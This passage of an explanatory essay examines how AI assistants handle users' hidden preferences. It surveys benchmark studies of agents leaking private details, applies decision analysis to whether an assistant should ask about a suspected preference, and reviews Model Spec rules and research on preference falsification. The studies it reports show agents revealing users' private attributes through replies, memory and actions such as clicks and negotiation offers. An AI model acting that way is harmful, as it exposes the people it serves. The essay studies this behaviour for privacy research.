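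The second model could make up to three guesses about the sender. It could name the right attribute by luck or from the person's ordinary notes, so the researchers repeated each task without the sensitive notes and subtracted the rate at which the model still guessed the attribute. If it were right in 30% of cases with the sensitive notes and 5% without them, the leakage would be 25 percentage points.

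They tried two sets of instructions. The baseline told the assistant to personalise its reply, and the privacy-aware version also told it to share only the personal details the recipient needed. Each table cell gives the baseline result first, then the privacy-aware result.

| Model | Direct leakage | Inferential leakage, three guesses | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
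| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

The privacy instruction is worth giving, since it reduced both kinds of leakage and lowered task completion by at most 2.3 points. But three of the models almost never stated the secret, and the guesser still worked it out in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases. Allowing three guesses explains little of this, since the guesser succeeded in 21.0%, 14.6% and 13.0% of cases for those models with only one guess. More reasoning didn't help much. With the privacy instruction, the guesser worked out GPT-6.1-Sol's secret with one guess in 21.0% to 24.8% of cases at every level of reasoning effort.

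Some of this inferential leakage is nearly direct. Huang and colleagues counted a leak as direct only if the reply contained a word from a list, which for diabetes included "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin". A request for certified kosher food counted as a clue to Judaism rather than a statement of it. A longer list of forbidden words would catch these replies, but it would be less useful against a request for an aisle seat and fully cooked food, which may suggest pregnancy.

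The percentages may also overstate how often a single reply leaks, because the researchers sampled five replies to each request and counted a leak if any of them revealed the secret. For GPT-6.1-Sol with the privacy instruction, the rate for a single reply could be from about 5% to 25%, depending on how many of the five replies leaked when at least one did.

The simulated recipient is quite different from Maya's manager. It was instructed to look for private attributes, which a busy manager might not do. But it saw only one message from a stranger, while her manager has known her for years and can ask questions.

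Diabetes, religion and debt are also facts about a person rather than wishes, so the rates don't measure how often an assistant would reveal that Maya wants to stay. Her wish might be harder to guess because it doesn't require special food or equipment. Or it might be easier, because her manager already wonders whether she wants to go and there are only two likely answers.

Removing the name of the condition from the notes, while leaving details such as insulin supplies, hardly changed GPT-6.1-Sol's leakage. With the privacy instruction and one guess, the rate fell only from 21.0% to 20.6%. Maya's reluctance might therefore leak even if her assistant only inferred it from notes that don't mention it.

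### More tasks and longer memories

An assistant that is discreet in each message can still reveal a lot over a year. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models detailed memories of invented people and had the models write to recipients such as loan officers and employers. They checked whether each message included what the recipient needed and left out what would violate contextual integrity. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the sensitive details in an inappropriate setting after one task, but 9.6% after 40. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may no longer hold, but any small risk per message will add up.

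Assistants that can open several applications have more to reveal. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, which tests agents with access to a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other applications. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, and the agent also sends personal shopping items. Of 15 agents, 12 leaked something in more than half of the 117 scenarios. Goel and Gurevych warn that this result doesn't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because they searched for scenarios that made other models leak.

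They also found that agents good at completing tasks weren't reliably discreet. If Maya asks for a summary of her week to send to her manager, a capable assistant might include everything on her to-do list, even a call about renewing her lease.

Sometimes no single conversation reveals the secret, but several together do. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases of this kind. For example, a user gives the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later, a public directory shows that the code refers to a counselling programme. The assistant might then mention the counselling in a packing list for the appointment.

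Across six memory systems, the assistant disclosed the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, though no task required it. These figures come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. A more capable model might be more discreet but also better at connecting the clues.

This makes it hard to protect Maya by checking each note for secrets when the assistant saves it. Her lease renewal, her search for a notice period and her unopened relocation form each look harmless on their own.

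An assistant's memory can also lead the user to reveal more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated users who each had 80 conversations with a support agent that saved a summary after every conversation. One user mentioned changing shifts, and in a later conversation the agent assumed that she worked shifts. She agreed and added a detail, which the agent also saved.

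To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers removed the agent's mentions of some personal attributes for ten conversations. Users' later disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as would be expected from the effect of mentions on users' next messages alone. Each mention had apparently made further mentions more likely, in addition to prompting an immediate answer.

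Kaneko and colleagues measured what someone could infer from the agent's whole record, not from messages it sent to other people. Maya faces that risk if her firm can read her account. If her assistant begins each conversation about the move with "since you'd rather stay", it invites her to explain why, and leaves her firm more to read. The researchers told the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced leakage to about the level of an agent that didn't consult its memory, without making the replies less helpful.

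### What Maya's employer would notice

Suppose Maya lets her assistant manage her calendar and answer routine messages. Because she wants to stay, it declines optional briefings about the new office to save her time. When her manager writes that the team can't wait to have her there, it drafts "Thanks, noted" because anything warmer would be insincere. Both decisions are reasonable and neither mentions her wish, but after a few weeks of decisions like these, her manager could probably guess it.

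Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, show that outsiders can infer what an assistant remembers about someone from the choices it makes for them, in actions as well as words. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, had agents built on older OpenAI models shop on Amazon and eBay for users whose messages contained irrelevant personal facts, such as a divorce. The agents revealed these facts about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through what they typed. Maya's assistant could make the same mistake by opening the page on notice periods while signed in to her firm's intranet.

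The offers an assistant makes can reveal a preference. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose assistant is negotiating an insurance premium with a limit of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases are getting smaller, so the insurer can guess that her limit is near $3,000. If Maya's assistant negotiated her relocation allowance and kept demanding more than other employees asked for, her firm might conclude that she didn't want to go.

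Rani simulated 3,000 such negotiations and trained programs to estimate the secret limit from the offers. The programs came close about 82% to 83% of the time. When the assistant varied its offers randomly, the programs came close only 33% to 40% of the time, but the share of successful negotiations fell from 97.0% to 90.4%. The programs had learned from negotiations without the random variation, so an insurer that had adapted to the variation might guess better.

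### What silence gives away

Maya's assistant could say nothing about the move instead of sending lukewarm replies, but silence is also informative if someone with nothing to hide would have spoken. If her colleagues' assistants pass on their enthusiasm and hers doesn't, her manager may wonder why. John, Barasz and Norton (2016) ran seven experiments on withholding personal information. In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, they argue that where people usually share such information, withholding it is conspicuous and therefore suspicious.

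Openly declining to answer can reveal even more. In some of Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, users were told not to state their personal attributes, and sometimes declined to discuss one the agent mentioned. Users without health insurance declined more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model's next guess about insurance became more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones, with a difference of 33 percentage points between the two changes. The difference was 30 points for citizenship and 11 for low income.

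A language model played these users, so the pattern partly reflects the model's assumptions about who would refuse. Still, it shows that a refusal can expose someone who has the secret and cast suspicion on someone who doesn't. One of Maya's colleagues might be eager to move but tell his assistant not to discuss moving because he is getting divorced. His manager could mistake the assistant's refusal for reluctance and give the promotion to someone else.

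An assistant can prevent this by never telling employers how any user feels about anything. Its silence about Maya would then reveal nothing, because it would be equally silent about a colleague who was eager to go. But it has to follow this rule before there is anything to hide. If it stops passing on Maya's feelings only after she asks how to refuse, the change is a clue that she doesn't want to go.

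### Behaving alike for everyone

The same reasoning applies to actions. What Maya's manager learns from a declined briefing depends on how much more often the assistant declines for reluctant users than for willing ones. If r is the chance that it declines for a reluctant user and w the chance that it declines for a willing one, then

odds of reluctance afterwards = odds beforehand × r/w

Suppose, with invented numbers, that her manager initially thinks there is a 30% chance she is reluctant, and that the assistant declines 15% of briefings for willing users because of ordinary clashes. The table shows what he would conclude if he knew these rates and the assistant decided separately about each briefing.

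| Briefings declined for reluctant users | Chance she is reluctant after one declined briefing | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 87% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% |
| 15% | 30% | 30% |

Declining less often slows the leak but doesn't stop it. With a 30% chance of declining, two declined briefings make her manager as suspicious as one would at 60%.

Rani's negotiating assistant aims for differential privacy, a formal version of this limit. It requires any observable behaviour to be at most a fixed factor more likely under one secret than under a similar one, apart from a small allowance. If the factor is 1 and the allowance is zero, Maya's manager learns nothing. That happens only in the last row of the table, where the assistant declines equally often for everyone.

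If the assistant behaves the same way for everyone, it protects Maya's secret, but she doesn't benefit from the assistant knowing it. She has to attend as many briefings as someone eager to move. If the assistant instead declined 60% of briefings for everyone, she would save time, but colleagues who wanted to attend would miss some of them.

One way to make an assistant behave the same whether or not there is a secret is to keep the secret from the part that deals with the employer. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out sensitive memories that a task doesn't need. Filtering can also help with the task. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant personal information beforehand, their shopping agents' success improved by up to 17.9%.

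But an assistant that doesn't know Maya's secret can't tell that her two-year lease would reveal it, so a filter would have to remove the lease as well. The MemJoin cases show how hard it is to find every such clue in advance.

The assistant could also use neutral replies for everyone. "Maya has received the form and will answer by Friday" is true whether she wants to go or not, so the assistant doesn't have to fake enthusiasm. This works less well if Maya has always written to her manager with jokes and exclamation marks, because he will compare the reply with her earlier messages rather than with replies from other people's assistants.

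If the landlord's assistant answers every applicant as it would for a landlord without prejudice, it keeps his secret and treats the applicants fairly. He loses only the chance to discriminate, which the assistant should deny him anyway.

Maya gives up something she is entitled to, so the assistant should act freely on her preference where only she can see the result. It can compare her options, remind her of the deadline and help her rehearse the conversation with her manager. In front of her employer, it should by default act as it would for someone who wanted to go, but without lying or committing her to anything. She may still prefer to skip a tedious briefing, even if that might make her manager suspicious. Huang and colleagues recommend that an assistant explain such a risk and get the user's approval before sending a reply that could reveal a secret.

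## Does asking the person settle the matter?

An assistant can ask a question before it decides what the person wants, not only to get approval for a risky reply. It can point out in private that her public stance and her other behaviour seem to conflict, and let her choose between them. With this fourth option, people who would act on the private preference can learn it from her, people who value confidentiality can keep others out of the conversation, and people who would defer to the public stance can see whether she stands by it.

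If Maya has asked how to refuse, the assistant doesn't need to ask what she wants, because she has already told it. Suppose instead that she has asked only for a moving timetable, and the assistant has noticed her lease renewal and her search for her notice period.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 37% chance that Maya is hiding a wish to stay, the figure for a flagged user in the invented detector example. It could act on that guess by asking human resources to take her off the list of volunteers. Let that be worth 10 if the guess is right and cost 8 if she really wants to go, with deferring to her public stance worth 0. These numbers are invented too. Acting is then worth

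0.37 × 10 − 0.63 × 8 = −1.3

so the assistant does better to defer. Now let it ask her first, at a cost of 1 for the interruption and the awkwardness. If she is falsifying, she admits it 70% of the time and the assistant acts. Otherwise it defers. Asking is worth

0.37 × 0.7 × 10 − 1 = +1.6

which beats both alternatives. But if the question itself could harm her and costs 5, its value falls to −2.4 and deferring wins.

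With a cost of 1, asking is the best choice whenever the chance of falsification is between about 14% and 64%. Below that range the assistant should defer, and above it the numbers favour acting without asking. The range shrinks as the cost rises, and once a question costs more than about 3.1, asking is never the best choice. (The sum ignores Maya's right to decide for herself. If acting without permission carried a penalty of its own, asking would win more often.)

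The assistant should also accept a user's denial that she is hiding what she wants. Of every hundred flagged users, about 11 would be falsifiers who deny it and 63 would be sincere, so someone who says she meant it has only a 15% chance of hiding something. Acting on the suspicion is better than deferring to her only if that chance is above 44%. Asking again would add almost nothing even if her second answer were independent of her first, and someone who has just denied something will probably deny it again.

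### Reactions to an AI's inferences

Whether the downside of asking is closer to 1 or to 5 depends partly on how people feel when they learn what an AI has concluded about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chats.

Each participant uploaded an exported chat history to a tool called the Reflective Layer. One model extracted facts from up to 100 recent conversations, and a second drew conclusions that went beyond those facts. For example, it might estimate someone's salary from a note that they work as a software engineer at Google. The tool produced about 7,400 inferences from about 3,700 messages. Participants browsed their own inferences and picked one that stood out in each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The tool then added the most sensitive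 remaining inference in each category. One person had too few to choose from, which left 215 inferences for the 18 participants to rate.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their comfort with the system having made an inference at 4.0 on average. Afterwards they rated themselves 4.3 for feeling interested and only 1.7 for feeling upset or afraid. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

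People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences in this group, which Monteiro and colleagues call the "creepy corner", had an average comfort of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected and 4.8 for those that were neither intrusive nor surprising. One woman, shown an inference that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected that anyone could work it out from her chats. Maya might feel the same if she had forgotten that the assistant could see her lease.

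Participants were also uncomfortable with 22 inferences that misrepresented them. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had asked for something once, and the tool recorded it as a habit.

Even accurate inferences could be unwelcome. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of those weren't worth the system knowing. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. In 15 cases, people were uncomfortable because the tool was right, for example about gender identity or unpublished research. Most participants also cared whether the system used what they typed for its original purpose. A student who had brainstormed for a course on acting in business, for instance, didn't think this showed an interest in acting.

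Participants then rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

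Participants saw the platform as a partner they had chosen and the others as outsiders. But each row pairs a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show how people would feel about the platform's own assistant acting for them. One participant wanted to approve a third-party tool's actions, at least at first.

These results suggest that asking someone privately about an ordinary matter often does little harm, but they are much weaker evidence about dangerous secrets. The participants were all in the United States, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and they had volunteered to upload their chats and look at the results. Someone who could lose his job or his freedom if his preference were known would have good reason not to sign up. The half of the participants who reported high concern about privacy were nearly as comfortable as the rest with the platform using the inferences,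 but nine people are too few to show that privacy concerns make little difference.

The average of 4.0 doesn't describe all 7,400 inferences either, because participants and the tool had picked out the striking and sensitive ones. Participants also judged accuracy themselves, so someone who didn't want to admit that an inference was true could have marked it as wrong. Monteiro and colleagues add that their tool may not infer the same things as a commercial assistant. The participants had set aside 90 minutes to look at inferences, whereas Maya only wanted a timetable.

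### How a question can go wrong

If Maya's firm can read her account and the assistant asks her, "Would you rather not move?", the firm can learn that the assistant suspects she doesn't want to. She can answer no, but the firm may not believe her, and staying silent could look worse.

The assistant may not know who can read the chat, so it has to allow for the chance that someone other than the user will. Suppose the user is a citizen who marches for a ruling party he despises, and a question would do him 1 unit of harm if only he sees it and 100 if the wrong person does. A 2% chance of exposure raises the expected harm to about 3 units. This exceeds the expected benefit of asking, 2.6 units, so the assistant should not ask.

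Asking a question can also influence the answer. The calculation assumed that a sincere user always says she meant what she said in public. But if the assistant asks Maya whether she has doubts, lists the evidence for them and offers to draft a refusal, she may start to think she must have doubts. If about a third of sincere users gave in to this suggestion, the harm from acting on their answers would cancel the benefit of asking. Undecided people are probably the most open to suggestion, and their behaviour is also the most likely to look contradictory.

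Some people will falsify their preferences to the AI as well, especially if they think it is assessing them. In the example, asking is worthwhile as long as at least 27% of falsifiers admit the truth, which seems a low threshold. But those who most need help may be the least willing to admit the truth. Suppose half the falsifiers would gain 16 from the assistant's help and admit the truth 40% of the time, while the other half would gain only 4 and always admit it. The average gain is still 10 and the average rate of admission is still 70%, but the value of asking falls from 1.6 to 0.9 because the people who don't admit the truth are those who would gain the most.

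Asking also can't uncover a preference that, like the would-be volunteer's, is hidden from the person who holds it.

### Answers that change within days

Even someone who answers candidly may give a different answer later. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people change their minds about the same question. They asked participants to choose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink.

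The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

On average, people departed from their own usual choice in 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and least consistent when the considerations conflicted. If someone randomly departs from her usual choice one time in ten, two of her answers to the same pair will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

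This matters for detecting preference falsification as well as for asking about it. The participants answered the same researchers each time, so a change of audience can't explain their inconsistency. If an assistant finds a difference between what Maya said on Monday and what she typed on Thursday, she might be wavering in the same way, without any social pressure.

Keswani and colleagues found that people changed in different ways. Some relied more and more on the one consideration that mattered most to them. They may have been tired or working out what they really thought. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each consideration. AI models trained on one session's answers generally got worse at predicting these people's later answers. The researchers conclude that we can't tell from choices alone why someone has changed, and that a system meant to find out will have to collect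 people's reasons.

Maya's assistant should therefore ask for her reasons, if she is willing to give them. A reason like "I'd miss my sister" is more likely to hold next month than "I can't face another meeting about this". The assistant should also check again before doing anything hard to undo, because an answer from three weeks ago may no longer reflect what she wants.

The kidney study may exaggerate how often Maya would waver, because its participants were members of the public judging imaginary strangers, while she knows her city and has lived with the question for months. It could also understate it, because two weeks gave participants little time to really change their minds. And about two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did fewer than three sessions, so the analysis may have left out some of those with the least consistent answers.

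### Naming the guess or offering options

The assistant could ask Maya directly: "You told your team you'd gladly move, but you've renewed your lease and looked up your notice period. Would you rather stay?" She would see what it suspected and why, and could explain that she did the search on her brother's behalf. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study valued both. They used the messages behind each inference to decide whether to correct it, and one wanted to be able to tell the system it was wrong because she had "only asked you one time".

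But a direct statement has most of the faults described above. It leaves a clear record, suggests an answer and may surprise her.

Alternatively, the assistant could deliver the timetable and add: "I can also list the costs of moving, questions to settle with your firm first, or the steps for postponing or withdrawing. Would any of these help?" This offer doesn't reveal that the assistant has inferred anything. Maya can ask for the last item without admitting anything, and a colleague who glanced at her screen would just think the assistant was being thorough. People with something to hide might be more likely to accept help offered this way than to answer a direct question, but that is only a guess, because Monteiro and colleagues tested only the direct approach.

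As with the declined briefings, this protects her only if the assistant makes the same offer to everyone who asks for a relocation timetable. The list also has to be balanced, because listing three ways to back out and none to go ahead would steer her as much as a leading question would.

The main drawback of offering options is that the guess stays in the assistant's notes. Maya can't correct a note she doesn't know about, and it may shape the assistant's advice for months. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting people accept or reject each new inference, later correct it or let it expire, and approve any use of it by someone else. They admit that constant review would be a burden. Their tool made about 410 inferences per person, so even at ten seconds each, checking them all would take over an hour.

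A list that Maya can open when she likes seems a better compromise. It also fits the evidence better, since the participants who reacted with curiosity had chosen to look. But if her employer can open the account, the list would give them a convenient record of her secrets, so the assistant shouldn't store the guess at all.

An AI could also ask every new user, before it has noticed anything, whether to mention apparent conflicts between what they say in public and in private. Because everyone gets the question, it doesn't imply that the AI has noticed a conflict. But people may not know in advance what they will want, an objection that one participant in Taheri and colleagues' study raised to a similar setting for memory.

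Offering Daniel options would work particularly well, because he may not have a settled preference for the assistant to name. The assistant could ask whether he wants to see his budget with the pledge kept, reduced, paused or ended, and he could say which he had in mind or that he was only curious. Asking the landlord can at most establish what he wants. If he confirms that he wants to exclude an ethnic group, the assistant has even more reason to refuse.

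### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have started to publish rules relevant to these choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, tells them to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In one of its examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. An assistant that took Maya off the relocation list based on a lease and a search would make a similar mistake.

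OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable ones, then the instructions of the application's developer, then those of the user. Guidelines come last, and a model may set them aside because of context or what it knows of the user's history. A model told to talk like a realistic pirate may therefore swear without explicit permission. Only an explicit instruction can change defaults at the user's level. An assistant following these rules could let its impression of Maya affect its tone, but on more important matters it would often need her to say what she wanted.

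The ranking also applies to Maya's public stance, because text that a model quotes or retrieves with a tool has no authority by default. If the assistant reads her cheerful message to her team in her mailbox, it should treat the message as information, not as an order to book a removal van. Her private request for help with refusing, however, is an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 add that a model may sometimes give weight to tool output if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

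When two instructions from the same person conflict, the later one normally wins. Daniel may once have told his assistant to talk him back into his pledge. If he later says in the same conversation that he has changed his mind and wants help stopping, the assistant should help him. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't show that his later wish is the more considered one. Keswani and colleagues leave that question open.

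In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for assistants that take actions. These assistants may act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. Under these rules, Maya's assistant couldn't send a refusal she hadn't approved just before her Friday deadline, even if it concluded that she would be glad of it later. A general instruction to look after her career would hardly count as agreement to send the refusal.

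*Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI favors this restraint because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The company wants its models to follow the ranking even when some people would disagree with the result, and doesn't want them to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative.

OpenAI's rules on wellbeing allow a model to do more than carry out requests. Under rules in place since October 2025, models should respond to signs of delusion or mania by acknowledging a person's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. Another rule from that month, which neither developers nor users can override, discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. This rule applies to Maya if the assistant becomes the only one she is honest with. Suggesting that she talk to her partner would follow the rule and still leave the choice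 to her.

OpenAI commits to protecting people's privacy when they interact with AI, but that commitment is too broad to settle whether an assistant should mention the lease. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so the rules are better evidence of the company's aims than of what an assistant will do.

The ranking helps Maya least if her firm built the assistant. The firm would then be the developer, and its instructions would outrank hers unless they broke one of OpenAI's rules. She might not be able to see the firm's instructions. If they told the assistant not to help staff withdraw from the move, it could ask her privately what she wanted but couldn't help her if she wanted to withdraw.

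## What happens when private preferences are counted across a population

The company that runs Maya's assistant may run millions of others, and it could look at all their chats together. Suppose it found that most employees who publicly welcome relocation privately ask how to refuse it. The employees couldn't know this, because each hears only what the others say in meetings.

Kuran's theory is mainly about what this kind of hidden agreement does to a society.

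### How unpopular arrangements last

The most direct effect is that a society keeps policies it would reject in a secret ballot, which Kuran called collective conservatism in his 1995 book. Everyone who feigns support adds to the pressure on everyone else. When Maya says she would gladly move, she makes it slightly harder for the next colleague to refuse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of research on how people learn from one another's behaviour, notes that Kuran used this idea to explain why India's caste system lasted so long.

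Falsification also leaves people less informed. To be convincing, falsifiers have to give reasons, and they leave out facts that point the other way. Maya's colleagues have heard that her partner is excited about the new city, but nobody has told them what she would give up by moving. New recruits who hear only such accounts may come to favour relocation sincerely. Kuran thought whole generations could support an institution because their elders, who had disliked it, never said why. Counting private preferences would then reveal no hidden opposition, although people might think differently if they knew what their elders had known.

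Preference falsification makes change sudden. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article about the 1989 fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments, argues that people who hid their dislike of those governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. The governments seemed invincible until enough people lost their fear, and then open opposition grew very quickly.

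### Ten people and their thresholds

Kuran explained this speed with thresholds, a concept the sociologist Granovetter (1978) had applied to riots. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must already be taking part before she joins. Joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Thresholds differ because some people need more safety than others, or gain more from taking part.

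Suppose each of ten people will dissent openly once a certain percentage of the group is dissenting, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person dissents whatever the others do, which puts dissent at 10%. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so dissent stays at 10%.

Now suppose an official insults one of the two people with a threshold of 20, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, and dissent reaches 20%. That is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20 to join, which brings in the person with a threshold of 30, and so on until dissent reaches 90% and only the person with a threshold of 100 has not joined.

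The result depends just as much on the next person in line. If his threshold had been 30 instead of 20, dissent would have stopped at 20%.

| Thresholds | Final share in open dissent |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

The same nine people might privately dislike the government in all three rows. A company that counted private preferences would get the same count each time and couldn't tell which society was about to change. According to *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026), counting the people with low enough thresholds is also not enough to estimate the probability of a cascade, because the cascade has to get through every intermediate stage.

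The outcome also depends on who can see whom. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025) presents a model, inspired by the Tunisian uprising, in which rebellion appears abruptly when people form new connections at random but grows gradually when the network is fixed or new connections don't last. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* uses a computer simulation of Kuran's theory to reproduce rare but sweeping cascades and examine how their likelihood depends on what citizens know about the rest of society.

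A published count would change that. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a model by Lohmann in which even a small protest can reveal strong opposition if it is larger than people expected, and the protest then grows explosively. A surprising statistic about private opinion might have a similar effect, without anyone having to protest first.

### What Saudi men believed about their neighbours

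The best test of what happens when people learn the private views of those around them comes from Saudi Arabia. Few Saudi wives worked outside the home at the time, and husbands commonly had the final word on whether they did. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) suspected that many husbands objected less than they thought other men did.

In October 2017, researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

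The researchers showed half the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Three to five months later, a survey company called the men again.

| Outcome | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
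| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess at support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance, but the others were statistically significant. The sign-up rate rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who hadn't overestimated support, and barely changed among those who had. This is what one would expect if the men had been responding to a mistaken idea of their neighbours' views, although the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant.

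The later results cover only 381 of the 500 men and rely on husbands' reports of what their wives had done. A second experiment avoids both problems. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day of telephone interviews from home and a day of interviewing in shopping malls, which paid 20% more. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the malls from 18% to about 33%. According to the company's records, the share who turned up for the work rose from 15% to about 26%.

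Many of these men probably kept quiet about their views rather than lying about them. In another survey, a large share said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men were the most mistaken about other men's views. The men don't seem to have been hiding their views from the researchers, since a list experiment in the national survey estimated support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

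Showing people a true figure may change their preferences as well as correct a mistake. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working outside the home, sign-ups were about 11 points higher for those who saw their group's figure. The group is too small to rule out chance, but Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the figure might have persuaded some of the men, or led them to follow a norm they still disliked. A company that published a count of private preferences might likewise change those preferences.

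The wording of the question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that students surveyed at King Saud University in Riyadh also underestimated support for women working, but questions about how a woman's job affects her family produced markedly different patterns. Someone can think women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to. Anyone reporting a hidden majority would therefore need to specify what its members had agreed to.

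### Counting chats with Clio

The Saudi men knew they were answering a survey. A company that wanted to use chats would have to infer people's answers from conversations they had for other reasons.

In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described Clio, a system for studying chats in bulk. Clio uses a model to extract features of each conversation, such as its topic. It groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst could, for instance, start at "workplace advice" and move down to "declining a transfer" without reading any chats.

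To protect privacy in Clio, Anthropic instructs the model to leave private details out of its summaries, discards groups that are too small, and uses a model to check the descriptions for identifying information before analysts see them. These safeguards make it unlikely that an analyst will learn about Maya, but they don't provide a mathematical guarantee. Anthropic has also used Clio to look for coordinated misuse, such as networks of accounts that produce spam. Bulk analysis can therefore help a company find particular accounts as well as describe its users in general, if the company keeps a link between the results and the accounts.

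Clio groups conversations by what people talk about, which is different from what they want. A large group of chats about declining transfers could include people who are venting, rehearsing both answers, or helping a sister. The group would include only people who use that company's assistant. To count private preferences, the company would also have to estimate what each person wants, and some of those estimates would be wrong.

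Some of those errors matter less for a population than for one person. The invented detector from earlier flagged 21.5% of users when only 10% were falsifying. But a company that knows it catches 80% of falsifiers and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else can recover the truth:

(0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.10

This is the same reasoning that lets survey researchers use randomised response.

However, the company has to know the error rates, and to measure them it would need a group of people whose private preferences it already knew. Suppose the detector flags 20% of sincere users instead of 15%. It would then flag 26% of all users, and the same correction would give 17% instead of 10%. With millions of users, the 17% estimate would have almost no sampling error, so it would look precise despite being 7 points too high.

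### Publishing, training or doing neither

If the company has a count it trusts, it could publish the figure with protection for individuals, use it in training its models without disclosing it, or do neither.

The company could protect individuals by adding random noise to the count before publishing it. Differential privacy, which Rani's negotiating assistant also used, sets the amount of noise. If each user can change the count by at most one, the company can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale 1/ε. Any published figure is then at most e^ε times as likely with Maya's chat in the data as without it. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, and the noise shifts the count by 10 people on average. An error of that size is trivial in a count of a million users, but it would protect Maya by making a count of her team of twelve useless.

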